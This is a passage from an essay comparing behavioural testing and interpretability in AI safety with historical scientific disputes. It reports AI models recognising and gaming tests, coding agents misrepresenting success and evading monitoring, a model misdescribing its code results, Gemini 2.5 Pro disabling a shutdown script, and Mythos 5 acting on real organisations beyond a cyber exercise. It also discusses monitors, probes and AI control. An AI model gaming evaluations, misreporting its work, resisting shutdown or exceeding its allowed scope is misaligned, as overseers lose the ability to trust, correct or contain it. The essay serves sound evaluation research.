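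Rates of misbehaviour in real use are just as hard to compare. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. About 2% contained a severe case of an agent misrepresenting its success, and about 2% contained a severe case of an agent evading monitoring. Anthropic's monitoring caught Mythos 5.1 getting round safety controls in fewer than 0.01% of completions. These figures aren't directly comparable, because a session can contain many completions, and the behaviours and models also differ.

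Developers have to base decisions on numbers like these. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, complains that Anthropic's judgements about whether a model has crossed a risk threshold are "a function of vibes". The company gathers a lot of data, finds the new model somewhat more capable than the last, and decides whether the difference is enough to cross the threshold. Mowshowitz thinks most of these decisions are good, but he wants to know what results would have led to a different decision on biological weapons.

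AI safety has no agreed quantity that both approaches calculate, so theorists can't prove them equivalent, and the claim of equivalence from the chemical case has no counterpart. The claim that a prediction can decide between the approaches is also weaker, because a contest settles the matter only for people who accept its scoring rule, which may favour one side. For example, if alignment means only that a model behaves well, testers can measure it directly, at least on the inputs they try, but if the model must also behave well for the right reasons, someone has to find out what its reasons are.

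Chemists did not always agree on what mattered most, but they did agree on what counted as a correct energy. The simplest VB function gave the better binding energy for hydrogen, simple MO theory was better at predicting which rings are stable, and each chemist had to decide which of these was more important. People who disagree about whistleblowing in AI do not even agree on which result is good. Some narrow questions about AI do have clear answers, such as whether an auditor found a planted flaw. The probability of catastrophe that the Alignment Research Center wants to estimate could also become a common measure if people agreed on what counts as a catastrophe. So decisive results are possible for one kind of failure at a time.

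### Models that recognise tests

A language model can recognise a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and act on a guess about what the testers want. Oxygen, by contrast, moves towards a magnet whether or not anyone is testing a theory. A measurement can disturb an electron, but the disturbance does not depend on what the physicist hopes to find.

In October 2025 Anthropic withheld the results of some tests of Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model often recognised them as tests, and the company did not trust the results to show what the model would do in a real situation (system card, quoted in Willison 2025). The tests were extreme scenarios designed to tempt the model into blackmail, attempted murder or framing somebody for a crime. A model may even identify the particular test. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in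 which that model recognised a benchmark of difficult web searches and decrypted the answers.

Models can become more aware of tests without being trained on them. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) tracks its model o3 through a stage of training meant only to improve the model's abilities. During that stage, the share of alignment tests in which o3's written reasoning mentioned such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within months.

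A model may stop mentioning tests and still recognise them, so counting how often it mentions them can be misleading. One of OpenAI's tests gives the model a reason to falsify a log. Between a late point in one stage of training and the model's release, the share of its answers containing reasoning about graders or oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. Over the same period, misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model learned to act well for good reasons or learned not to mention the grader.

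Internal measurements can help show whether a model thinks it is being tested. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had an AI investigator read transcripts, mostly from an early version of the model, using a natural language autoencoder, which puts activations into words. In one transcript, the model talked for many simulated months to a user who had become dependent on it. The model behaved well, refusing to make major decisions for the user and suggesting friends and a therapist. Nobody had mentioned a test or a grader, but the tool's output described the conversation as a "reward-model scoring example". In some other cases, the model seemed to realise that the test was whether it would refuse a request, and complied anyway. Anthropic did not regard any of this as a sign of significant misalignment, and the tool's explanations can be wrong.

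Anthropic later used internal evidence of this kind to estimate how common the problem is. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the company linked a belief about being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. As cheema points out, Anthropic did not say whether the belief made Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much. In its June system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic had described the effects on behaviour as modest.

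Two experiments published in November 2026 measured the effect directly. The first, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), gave models a task that tempted them to cheat, then added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2, the general-release version of Mythos 5.2, cheated in 34% of attempts without the line and 7% with it. Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment was a couple of days' work on a single task, so the exact figures may not hold up.

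Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found no significant change in results when they told an agent only that it was being evaluated. When they also stated the evaluation's purpose, the results changed a great deal, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was true or false. This is compatible with the result for Fable 5.2, because the added line revealed what the benchmark measured. Hsu and Arnesen also found that all six of their models did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use, so evaluation awareness can make a model look more dangerous than it is, as well as safer.

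This most weakens the claim that a surprising prediction can decide between the approaches. If a model behaves as one approach predicted, it may have done so only because it recognised the experiment. The mathematical relation between weights and behaviour is unaffected, because a model can recognise a test only from its input. A complete table of the model's outputs for every input would therefore include every such case, but testers have only a sample of that table.

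A defender can reply that this problem has practical remedies. Researchers can study real use, as Zhang did, or have a new model continue conversations that users had with an older one. Cam (2026), in *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*, suggests removing details of tests and monitoring from training data, but admits that the case for this still rests largely on intuition. Interpretability researchers can also suppress a model's internal representation of being in a test and see whether its behaviour changes, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. These remedies should work best for everyday situations. Testers can't wait for a rare and catastrophic situation to arise in real use, so they have to stage it, and a model is likely to find the staged version suspicious.

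### Time and the cost of mistakes

Chemists took decades to change theories, and their mistakes did little harm. The wrong answer about cyclobutadiene led to little more than some failed attempts to make it. The molecules also stayed the same, so a binding energy measured in the 1930s was still useful fifty years later.

AI developers replace their models within months. METR, an outside evaluator of AI models, published findings on Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, on Mythos 5.1 twelve weeks later, and on Mythos 5.2 ten weeks after that. METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks but could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities without developing harder tasks. For Mythos 5.1, METR had ten business days to run its own tests, but it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks.

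Findings about models go out of date just as quickly. For example, peralice published evidence that models often keep cheating even when they are obviously in a test, but four days later the newly released Fable 5.2 was an exception.

Mistakes in AI safety work can also harm people outside the laboratory, a risk that calculating the energy of benzene did not carry. In one exercise, the UK AI Security Institute asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, which was its standard practice at the time, and the safeguards of the general-release version were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of the 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations.

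The shortage of time matters most for the claims that one theory replaced the other and that a proof reconciled their supporters. Even if both claims were true of chemistry, the process took decades, and a company deciding whether to release a model next month can't wait that long. It is also harder in AI safety to give the losing side of a contest a second chance, because developers may have withdrawn the models used in the first round by the time that side's tools have improved.

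A defender's best reply is that AI research moves faster too. Researchers found within days that Fable 5.2 responded differently to an announced test, and a new tool soon changed the ranking in AuditBench. A good method can also outlast the models it was first tried on. Chemists, too, made progress before they had a mature theory. Pauling's rough estimate for the amide group was good enough to help with protein structures.

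Developers can also learn from their mistakes. After incidents with a model built for long tasks, OpenAI stopped using it internally, rebuilt the safeguards and turned the failures into new tests. It found that improving the model's results on these tests made its behaviour safer in real use. This works as long as the early failures are small enough to recover from. Anthropic's *Risk Report* makes a separate argument about irreversible threats, which would leave a developer no second attempt.

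## Ways to reconcile rival approaches, judged by other historical cases

Chemists kept both bonding theories because each works better for some problems. Even if AI safety resembled chemistry more closely, this would be only one example. Pitt (2001), in *The Dilemma of Case Studies*, explains why such examples are hard to use. Philosophers who choose a historical case because it illustrates their point may have fitted the history to the point. If they start from the history instead, they still can't reasonably generalise from one case "or even two or three".

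Simple arithmetic supports Pitt. Suppose somebody picks three past disputes at random and finds that both sides kept their methods in all three. Disputes that ended some other way could still make up 63% of the total, because three random picks would then miss all of them about one time in twenty. People also rarely pick at random, and they tend to remember famous disputes from fields that succeeded and overlook disputes that left a field stuck.

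In *Why the dilemma of case studies misses the point*, Scholl, Nickelsen and Räz treat the first half of Pitt's dilemma as selection bias and look for an explicit method to deal with it. Bolinska and Martin reply in *Negotiating History* that such biases also affect other ways of gaining knowledge. They would rely on a case only if the features one wants to learn from largely explain how it turned out. By that standard, chemistry is a poor example of reconciliation by proof, because chemists went on disagreeing for decades after they had the proof.

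Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science, suggests a more modest use for history, in which one episode supplies a concept in concrete form and people then try it out on other episodes. Past disputes can at least show that an outcome is possible and what helped bring it about. Rival approaches have been reconciled in at least four ways: by a proof of equivalence, by a division of labour, by each checking the other, and by one absorbing or replacing the other.

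### Proof of equivalence

Physicists got a proof of equivalence much faster than chemists did, and it made more difference. In 1925 Werner Heisenberg, Max Born and Pascual Jordan developed matrix mechanics, which represents an electron's position and momentum as infinite tables of numbers. Erwin Schrödinger finished his first paper on wave mechanics in January 1926, and by March he had an argument that the two theories were equivalent.

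The central step is short. In matrix mechanics, the order of multiplication matters: position times momentum, *xp*, differs from *px* by *i*ħ, where *i* is the square root of −1 and ħ is a constant of nature. In wave mechanics, *x* means "multiply the wave function by *x*", and *p* means "take its slope and multiply by −*i*ħ". For any wave function ψ with slope ψ′:

*xp*ψ − *px*ψ = −*i*ħ*x*ψ′ + *i*ħ(ψ + *x*ψ′) = *i*ħψ

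Schrödinger's operations therefore obey Heisenberg's rule, and a physicist can use them to fill in Heisenberg's tables. The argument had gaps, which John von Neumann closed over the next few years.

Matrix mechanics and wave mechanics were easier to reconcile because both were already precise and had given the same energy levels for the hydrogen atom. The proof of their equivalence also covered the theories physicists were using, whereas the proof for molecular orbital and valence bond theory covered complete versions that nobody could calculate for a large molecule. After 1926 most physicists calculated with waves because they already knew how to solve equations of that type. Schrödinger and Heisenberg still disagreed about what the mathematics meant, including whether electrons really jump from one state to another.

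AI safety has nothing so precise on either side. The Alignment Research Center's attempt to estimate failure rates from a model's weights comes closest, and its methods so far work on small networks with random weights. A developer could sensibly pay mathematicians to continue that work, but can't yet use it to decide whether to release a particular model.

### Division of labour

Nineteenth-century chemists had several imperfect ways of working out the weights of atoms. They knew that water contains eight grams of oxygen for every gram of hydrogen. If a water molecule has one oxygen atom and one hydrogen atom, the oxygen atom weighs 8 times as much as the hydrogen atom. If it has one oxygen atom and two hydrogen atoms, the oxygen atom weighs 16 times as much as each hydrogen atom. Chemists could calculate the weights from the formula or the formula from the weights, but they couldn't observe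 either.

In Chang's account, chemists responded by developing several systems at once. One relied only on the weights of substances that combine, while others relied on the volumes of gases, on what an electric current could separate, or on which atoms could replace another in a compound. Each system worked best on certain problems. The weight-only system, for example, was good for chemical analysis, and the electrical one suited substances that a current separates cleanly. Using several systems worked because a chemist could usually tell which one suited the substance being studied.

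Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, propose a similar division for AI, by type of claim. They think behavioural tests are enough to show that a model has a certain ability, or that its bias stays within some limit. To show that a model has no hidden objective, they also want evidence from inside it, because a model that hides an objective during testing leaves the same record as one that never had it.

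Seth and Sankarapu mainly criticize laws and official guidelines. They looked at 21, including the EU's AI Act and California's SB-53, and discussed seven in detail. Each of the seven calls for at least some claims that independent evaluators cannot currently verify. The AI Act, for instance, requires human overseers to "correctly interpret" a system's output but does not specify how accurate an interpretation has to be. Their count is less reliable than their argument, because they checked only four of the 21 against the primary legal texts and relied on secondary sources for the others.

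The best case for relying on behavioural tests comes from aviation and medicine, where regulators accept probabilistic evidence. A developer can likewise combine good tests with a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Seth and Sankarapu answer that engineers know fairly well how aircraft fail, and that physics limits the conditions an aircraft will meet. A defender of testing could reply that doctors prescribe some medicines without fully understanding how they work, because trials showed that they were effective. This is a good argument for judging most of a model's abilities by testing. It is weaker for hidden objectives, because a model, unlike a medicine, may recognise a test and change its behaviour.

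Another argument for doing without internal evidence comes from AI control, the design of safeguards that limit the harm a model can do, whatever its aims. If the safeguards are good enough, a developer may not need to know whether the model has a hidden objective. Seth and Sankarapu accept control as a complement to internal evidence, but they reply that it limits risk only while the safeguards hold, and that laws often concern the model itself.

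A division of labour also works only if each side can do its share. Seth and Sankarapu admit that interpretability is not mature enough to close the gap on its own, and the audit experiments support this. Even auditors with a natural language autoencoder usually failed to find the objective planted in Anthropic's test model. A developer who relied entirely on the interpretability team to find hidden objectives would have little evidence about them.

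### Each approach checking the other

Chemists settled the atomic weights when different systems began to agree. Chemists who classified compounds by which atoms could replace which came to believe that an oxygen atom really holds two hydrogen atoms, and a carbon atom four. Their formulas matched those derived from gas volumes well enough for chemists to combine the systems. By the 1860s chemists largely agreed on the weights in use today. Each system had been circular or doubtful by itself, but the systems rested on different facts, so they were unlikely to all give the same wrong formulas.

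In *The Dilemma of Case Studies Resolved*, Burian answers Pitt partly with cases showing that separate disciplines can find independent ways to study something nobody can see, and can correct each other's systematic biases. How much this helps depends on how independent the methods are. If two tests each miss a flaw 20% of the time, for unrelated reasons, both will miss it 4% of the time. If they miss it for the same reason, the second test adds nothing, and both will still miss it 20% of the time.

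In 2024 Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. Auditors with access to a model's internals can attack it more effectively, retrain it and study its workings, and access to documents and training data lets them design better-targeted tests. Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to disclose how much access they had, so that readers could judge the results. The argument for giving auditors more ways to check a model did not depend on interpretability being better than testing.

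Seth and Sankarapu say that outside evaluators have gained more access since then, but that the evidence they produce is still overwhelmingly behavioural. They propose a pilot in which a developer claims, for example, that its model reliably refuses to help make biological weapons. Besides the refusal rate, the developer would supply evidence of three kinds:

- a linear probe that detects from the model's activations whether a prompt calls for a refusal
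- an experiment showing that the model refuses much less often when certain parts are disabled
- a comparison showing that the relevant pattern appeared during safety training and was not there before

An independent evaluator would repeat all this on hardware that keeps the weights secret, with a computing budget fixed in advance, such as one day on a single advanced chip. The developer could not set the minimum standards. The evaluator would publish the result even if the evidence failed to reproduce.

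Seth and Sankarapu think the strongest objection to the pilot is that it might replace weak behavioural evidence with equally weak internal evidence that looks more scientific. They answer that agreement between three kinds of evidence is harder to fake than one good result. This is true up to a point, but all three could still fail together, because the evaluator would run the developer's own code on the developer's own model, and a developer could train a model to produce a pattern that satisfies the probe.

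Even an excellent probe can raise mostly false alarms if what it looks for is rare. Seth and Sankarapu cite probes that catch 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. If one answer in a thousand were deceptive, then out of 100,000 answers such a probe would catch 95 to 99 of the 100 deceptive ones and wrongly flag about 1,000 honest ones. Only about one alarm in eleven would be correct, so somebody would have to check each one by other means.

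They expect probes, and simpler versions of the disabling experiment, to be practical now for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The full protocol is not yet practical for models with more than 400 billion, partly because secure hardware can't run them efficiently. They would revise their view if, for example, over the next two or three years evaluators regularly caught hidden objectives before release without internal evidence, or the pilot's methods proved no better than good behavioural tests at detecting sophisticated misaligned models.

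### How a system card combines the evidence

Anthropic already uses both behavioural and interpretability evidence when it assesses a new model. The alignment chapter of its system card for Mythos 5.1 begins with reports from early use, a review of the training data and the automated behavioural audit. The analysis of the model's internals comes later, in a section on the assessment's reliability. According to Mowshowitz's outline, the card for Mythos 5.2 also puts this analysis after the audit. Anthropic therefore seems to use interpretability mainly to decide how far to trust the behavioural results.

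For Mythos 5.2, an AI investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10 for evaluation awareness. As cheema explains, a score of 1 means the tools found no sign of the model treating the situation as a test. Scores from 2 to 5 mean the signs were weak or unconnected to what the model did, and scores of 6 or more mean the signs were connected to a particular choice the model made. The 43% that Anthropic reported is the share of transcripts scoring 6 or more.

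*Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of earlier findings, reports that in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts, whether or not this affected its behaviour. The two figures measure different things, so the difference between them doesn't show how much awareness grew.

Anthropic appears to decide case by case what to do when the evidence conflicts. It withheld some results for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model recognised the tests. When it suppressed Claude Opus 4.7's internal representation of being tested, deceptive behaviour rose more sharply than in any earlier generation. Anthropic called this moderately concerning but still released the model. Mythos 5 did about as well as Opus 4.8 in behavioural tests, but Anthropic's interpretability analysis indicated that the model was aware of crossing a line when it took reckless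 actions for a user, which would make those actions harder to excuse as accidents.

Sometimes two measurements of the same thing disagree. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a review of that model's system card, describes one measure on which the model mentioned being tested more often than recent models did, while data from the automated auditing tool Petri suggested the opposite. Anthropic rejected the Petri result, which was the more reassuring of the two, and seemed confident that it was wrong.

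A correct result is easy to dismiss as a fault in the method that produced it. In peralice's tests that tempt models to cheat, Fable 5.2 cheated in only about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for the next best model. The automatic graders flagged some runs in which the model's own account sounded honest, and peralice at first blamed bugs in the graders. A closer look showed that the model had misdescribed the numbers in its code.

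The checks may also not be independent. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* points out that most of the evaluators came from the same model family as the model under test, so they may agree because they share assumptions. The internal analysis has a similar problem because it relies on an AI investigator reading explanations that another language model wrote. A developer could reduce this risk by using investigators from other companies and having people check a sample of transcripts without seeing the AI's verdict.

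The alignment assessment is also only one part of the case for release. Anthropic's *Risk Report* gives four reasons for thinking that its models are very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment that affects everything they do: the alignment assessment, the company's experience with earlier models, its experience with adversarially designed training, and the details of how it trained the models in question. The report also lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

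Combining several arguments is reasonable when none is very reliable. But this makes it hard to tell what internal finding would be bad enough to stop a release, just as Mowshowitz could not tell what result would have crossed the threshold for biological weapons. A developer could fix this by writing down, before the audit, which disagreements would delay a release until somebody explained them.

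### One approach absorbing the other

The dispute between behaviourists and cognitive psychologists is closer to the AI dispute than anything in chemistry, because it was about whether to explain behaviour by internal states. In 1913 the American psychologist John B. Watson argued that psychologists should study only behaviour that others can observe. B. F. Skinner, the best-known later behaviourist, did not deny that internal states exist, but he thought they were no use for predicting behaviour. He looked for the causes of behaviour in a person's surroundings and past experience.

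By the 1970s cognitive psychologists, who explain behaviour by how the mind processes information, had become the leading group in American psychology. In a famous 1966 experiment, Saul Sternberg asked people to memorise a few digits and then say whether a new digit was among them. Each extra digit on the list added about 38 milliseconds to their response time. Sternberg inferred that people compare the new digit with the memorised ones one at a time. The increase was the same whether the answer was yes or no, so people seemed to go through the whole list even after finding a match.

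This claim was about the inside of the mind, but all the evidence for it was behaviour. The cognitive psychologists had kept the behaviourists' careful measurements and dropped their ban on inner explanations. Their approach won support because they could use the older methods and still ask questions the behaviourists had avoided. Behaviourism survives as a smaller field with its own journals and therapies.

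James Townsend later showed that the new explanations were less secure than they seemed, because a system that compares all the digits at once, but works more slowly when there are more of them, can produce the same reaction times. Unlike Sternberg, AI researchers can look inside the system they are studying to see which account is right, although, as with the XOR network, more than one explanation may still fit.

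The comparison with AI is inexact because few behavioural evaluators share Skinner's view that internal states are useless for prediction. But Karvonen and colleagues found that reading activations did not improve predictions of ordinary behaviour, which is consistent with his view.

Interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind have begun to adopt behavioural methods. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda's team says it has stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. The team now chooses a problem that matters for safety, finds a measurable task that stands in for it, and tries the simplest methods first, including black-box ones. It says this approach is broader than mechanistic interpretability and that it doesn't much care what the work is called.

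One of its investigations needed no interpretability tools. Gemini 2.5 Pro had to solve a series of mathematics problems, and learned that it would be shut down if it asked for the next one before finishing them all. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when asked to allow the shutdown. This looked like self-preservation, but the researchers read the model's written reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied.

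In another case the internal method was essential. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed misaligned behaviour in 0% of cases on Anthropic's usual alignment tests, but it was good at recognising tests. Researchers then changed its activations by subtracting a direction associated with being tested, and the rate rose to about 8%. They still measured the result by observing the model's behaviour. The 8% may not be the model's true rate, because changing the activations could affect more than its awareness of tests. Subtracting other directions of the same size would help to separate these effects. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda took this case as a sign that simple methods can beat complicated ones.

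The team changed direction partly because of its experience with sparse autoencoders. It had spent much of 2024 making them reconstruct activations more accurately, without learning what that accuracy was useful for. It had also expected a classifier built on the autoencoders' features to perform better on unfamiliar data, and was mostly wrong. The team still recommends sparse autoencoders for discovering things nobody knew to look for.

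Critics worry that this approach will displace attempts to understand models. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that researchers take on the extra work of interpretability but compete against black-box methods that don't require it. Work then survives by scoring well, even if it explains nothing. A commenter on the team's post added that nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's or Darwin's discoveries, least of all within ten years.

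Nanda's team agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thinks too many already do. The team also says that a task can test understanding directly, for instance by having researchers use an explanation to make a prediction that could turn out false. This partly answers the objection. Psychologists made progress this way, by drawing testable predictions from ideas about the mind. But research that takes ten years to produce useful understanding would still lose most contests in the meantime, so a field that funded only the winners would probably never reach that understanding.

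### Staff, access and release decisions

Each form of reconciliation would lead a developer to organise safety work differently.

| Form | Staff | Access | Release decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of equivalence | Mathematicians | Weights of small networks, for now | Unaffected until a method works on real models |
| Division of labour | Separate teams, each responsible for certain claims | Testers need outputs; interpretability researchers need weights too | Each claim needs its own kind of evidence |
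| Checking each other | Two teams that report separately on the same claims | Both need the same version of the model; outsiders need secure access to weights | An unexplained disagreement causes a delay or tighter safeguards |
| Absorption | One team that uses any method | The team needs everything | Depends on the best answer, whatever its source |

Checking costs the most, because two teams must study the same question. It also takes time, and METR had little when it tested Mythos 5.1. So a developer might reserve checking for the few claims that could lead to a catastrophe if wrong, and rely on one kind of evidence for the rest.

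Absorption takes the least effort, but it is hard to copy outside a large company. A team at a developer can switch from testing a model with prompts to examining its activations in an afternoon. An outside evaluator who has only a chat window can use only black-box methods, and so can't find out whether another kind would have worked better.

The law can also affect the choice. California's vetoed bill SB-1047 would have required an outside party to judge whether a model was safe. Its successor, SB-53, still covers catastrophic risk but, as Seth and Sankarapu note, relies on disclosure by developers instead. Without a requirement for outside assessment, outsiders depend on developers to give them access voluntarily.

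### When to keep several approaches going

The case for keeping rival approaches is strongest when the evidence is scattered. Chang illustrates this with the electrolysis of water, in which an electric current produces hydrogen and oxygen at separate electrodes, sometimes several inches apart. If the current simply splits water molecules, both gases should appear in the same place.

Chemists had several explanations for why an electric current through water produces hydrogen at one electrode and oxygen at the other. Johann Ritter thought that water was an element, which became oxygen by combining with positive electricity and hydrogen by combining with negative. Others thought the current carried one of the gases invisibly through the water. Theodor Grotthuss proposed a chain of water molecules between the electrodes, each passing a particle to its neighbour. Chemists did not settle on one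 explanation for most of the nineteenth century. Near its end, Svante Arrhenius built a successful theory by combining ideas from three rival systems, including charged particles from one and molecules that split by themselves from another.

Chang believes that Arrhenius could not have combined the rival systems if one had won early, but nobody can test this counterfactual. Chemists also did not tolerate every view, and they mostly suppressed Ritter's, which Arrhenius did not use in his combination.

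Other fields have done well with a single method. Linguists reconstructed much of the lost ancestor of the Indo-European languages by comparing related words to find regular sound changes. In 1879 Ferdinand de Saussure used this kind of reasoning to infer that the ancestor had consonants that no known language preserved. Almost fifty years later, linguists found traces of them in Hittite, which nobody could read in 1879.

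Adam Shimi, an AI safety researcher who draws on Chang's work, attributes such differences to where the evidence is. One good method may be enough when most of the evidence is in one place, but researchers need several approaches when it is spread across several places. AI safety looks more like the second case, because useful evidence has come from a model's outputs, its activations and its training data.

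Shimi distinguishes four levels at which research can vary. A single researcher can use many methods, such as questioning a model and reading its activations during an audit. Different researchers can take different approaches to the same question, such as whether a model has a hidden objective. They can also state the field's problem in different precise ways. For example, one group might define safety as the absence of bad aims and another as a low probability of catastrophe. Finally, researchers can work on different problems. Shimi expects the greatest benefits from variety in approaches and in ways of stating the problem.

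Shimi is wary of working on several problems, because researchers will drift towards the easier ones. This does little harm if the aim is to learn about the world in general, but he thinks AI alignment is a problem that people have to solve. Everybody could end up working on related questions while the hard part remained untouched.

Nanda's team recognises this risk in its own approach. A lie detector that works only when a model privately states that it is about to lie could do very well on a test and still miss strategic deception. The team tells researchers to keep checking whether a task still represents the real goal, and to replace it when it doesn't.

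The pilot that Seth and Sankarapu propose has the same weakness. Their main complaint is that behavioural tests can't show that a model has no hidden objective. But the pilot accepts only claims that an evaluator can check on a prepared set of examples, and its main example is whether a model refuses dangerous requests. Nobody has a set of examples that shows whether an ordinary model has a hidden objective. On that harder question they cite, among other evidence, Anthropic's auditing game, in which every successful team also had the training data. The pilot could succeed completely without showing how to tell whether a model has a hidden objective.
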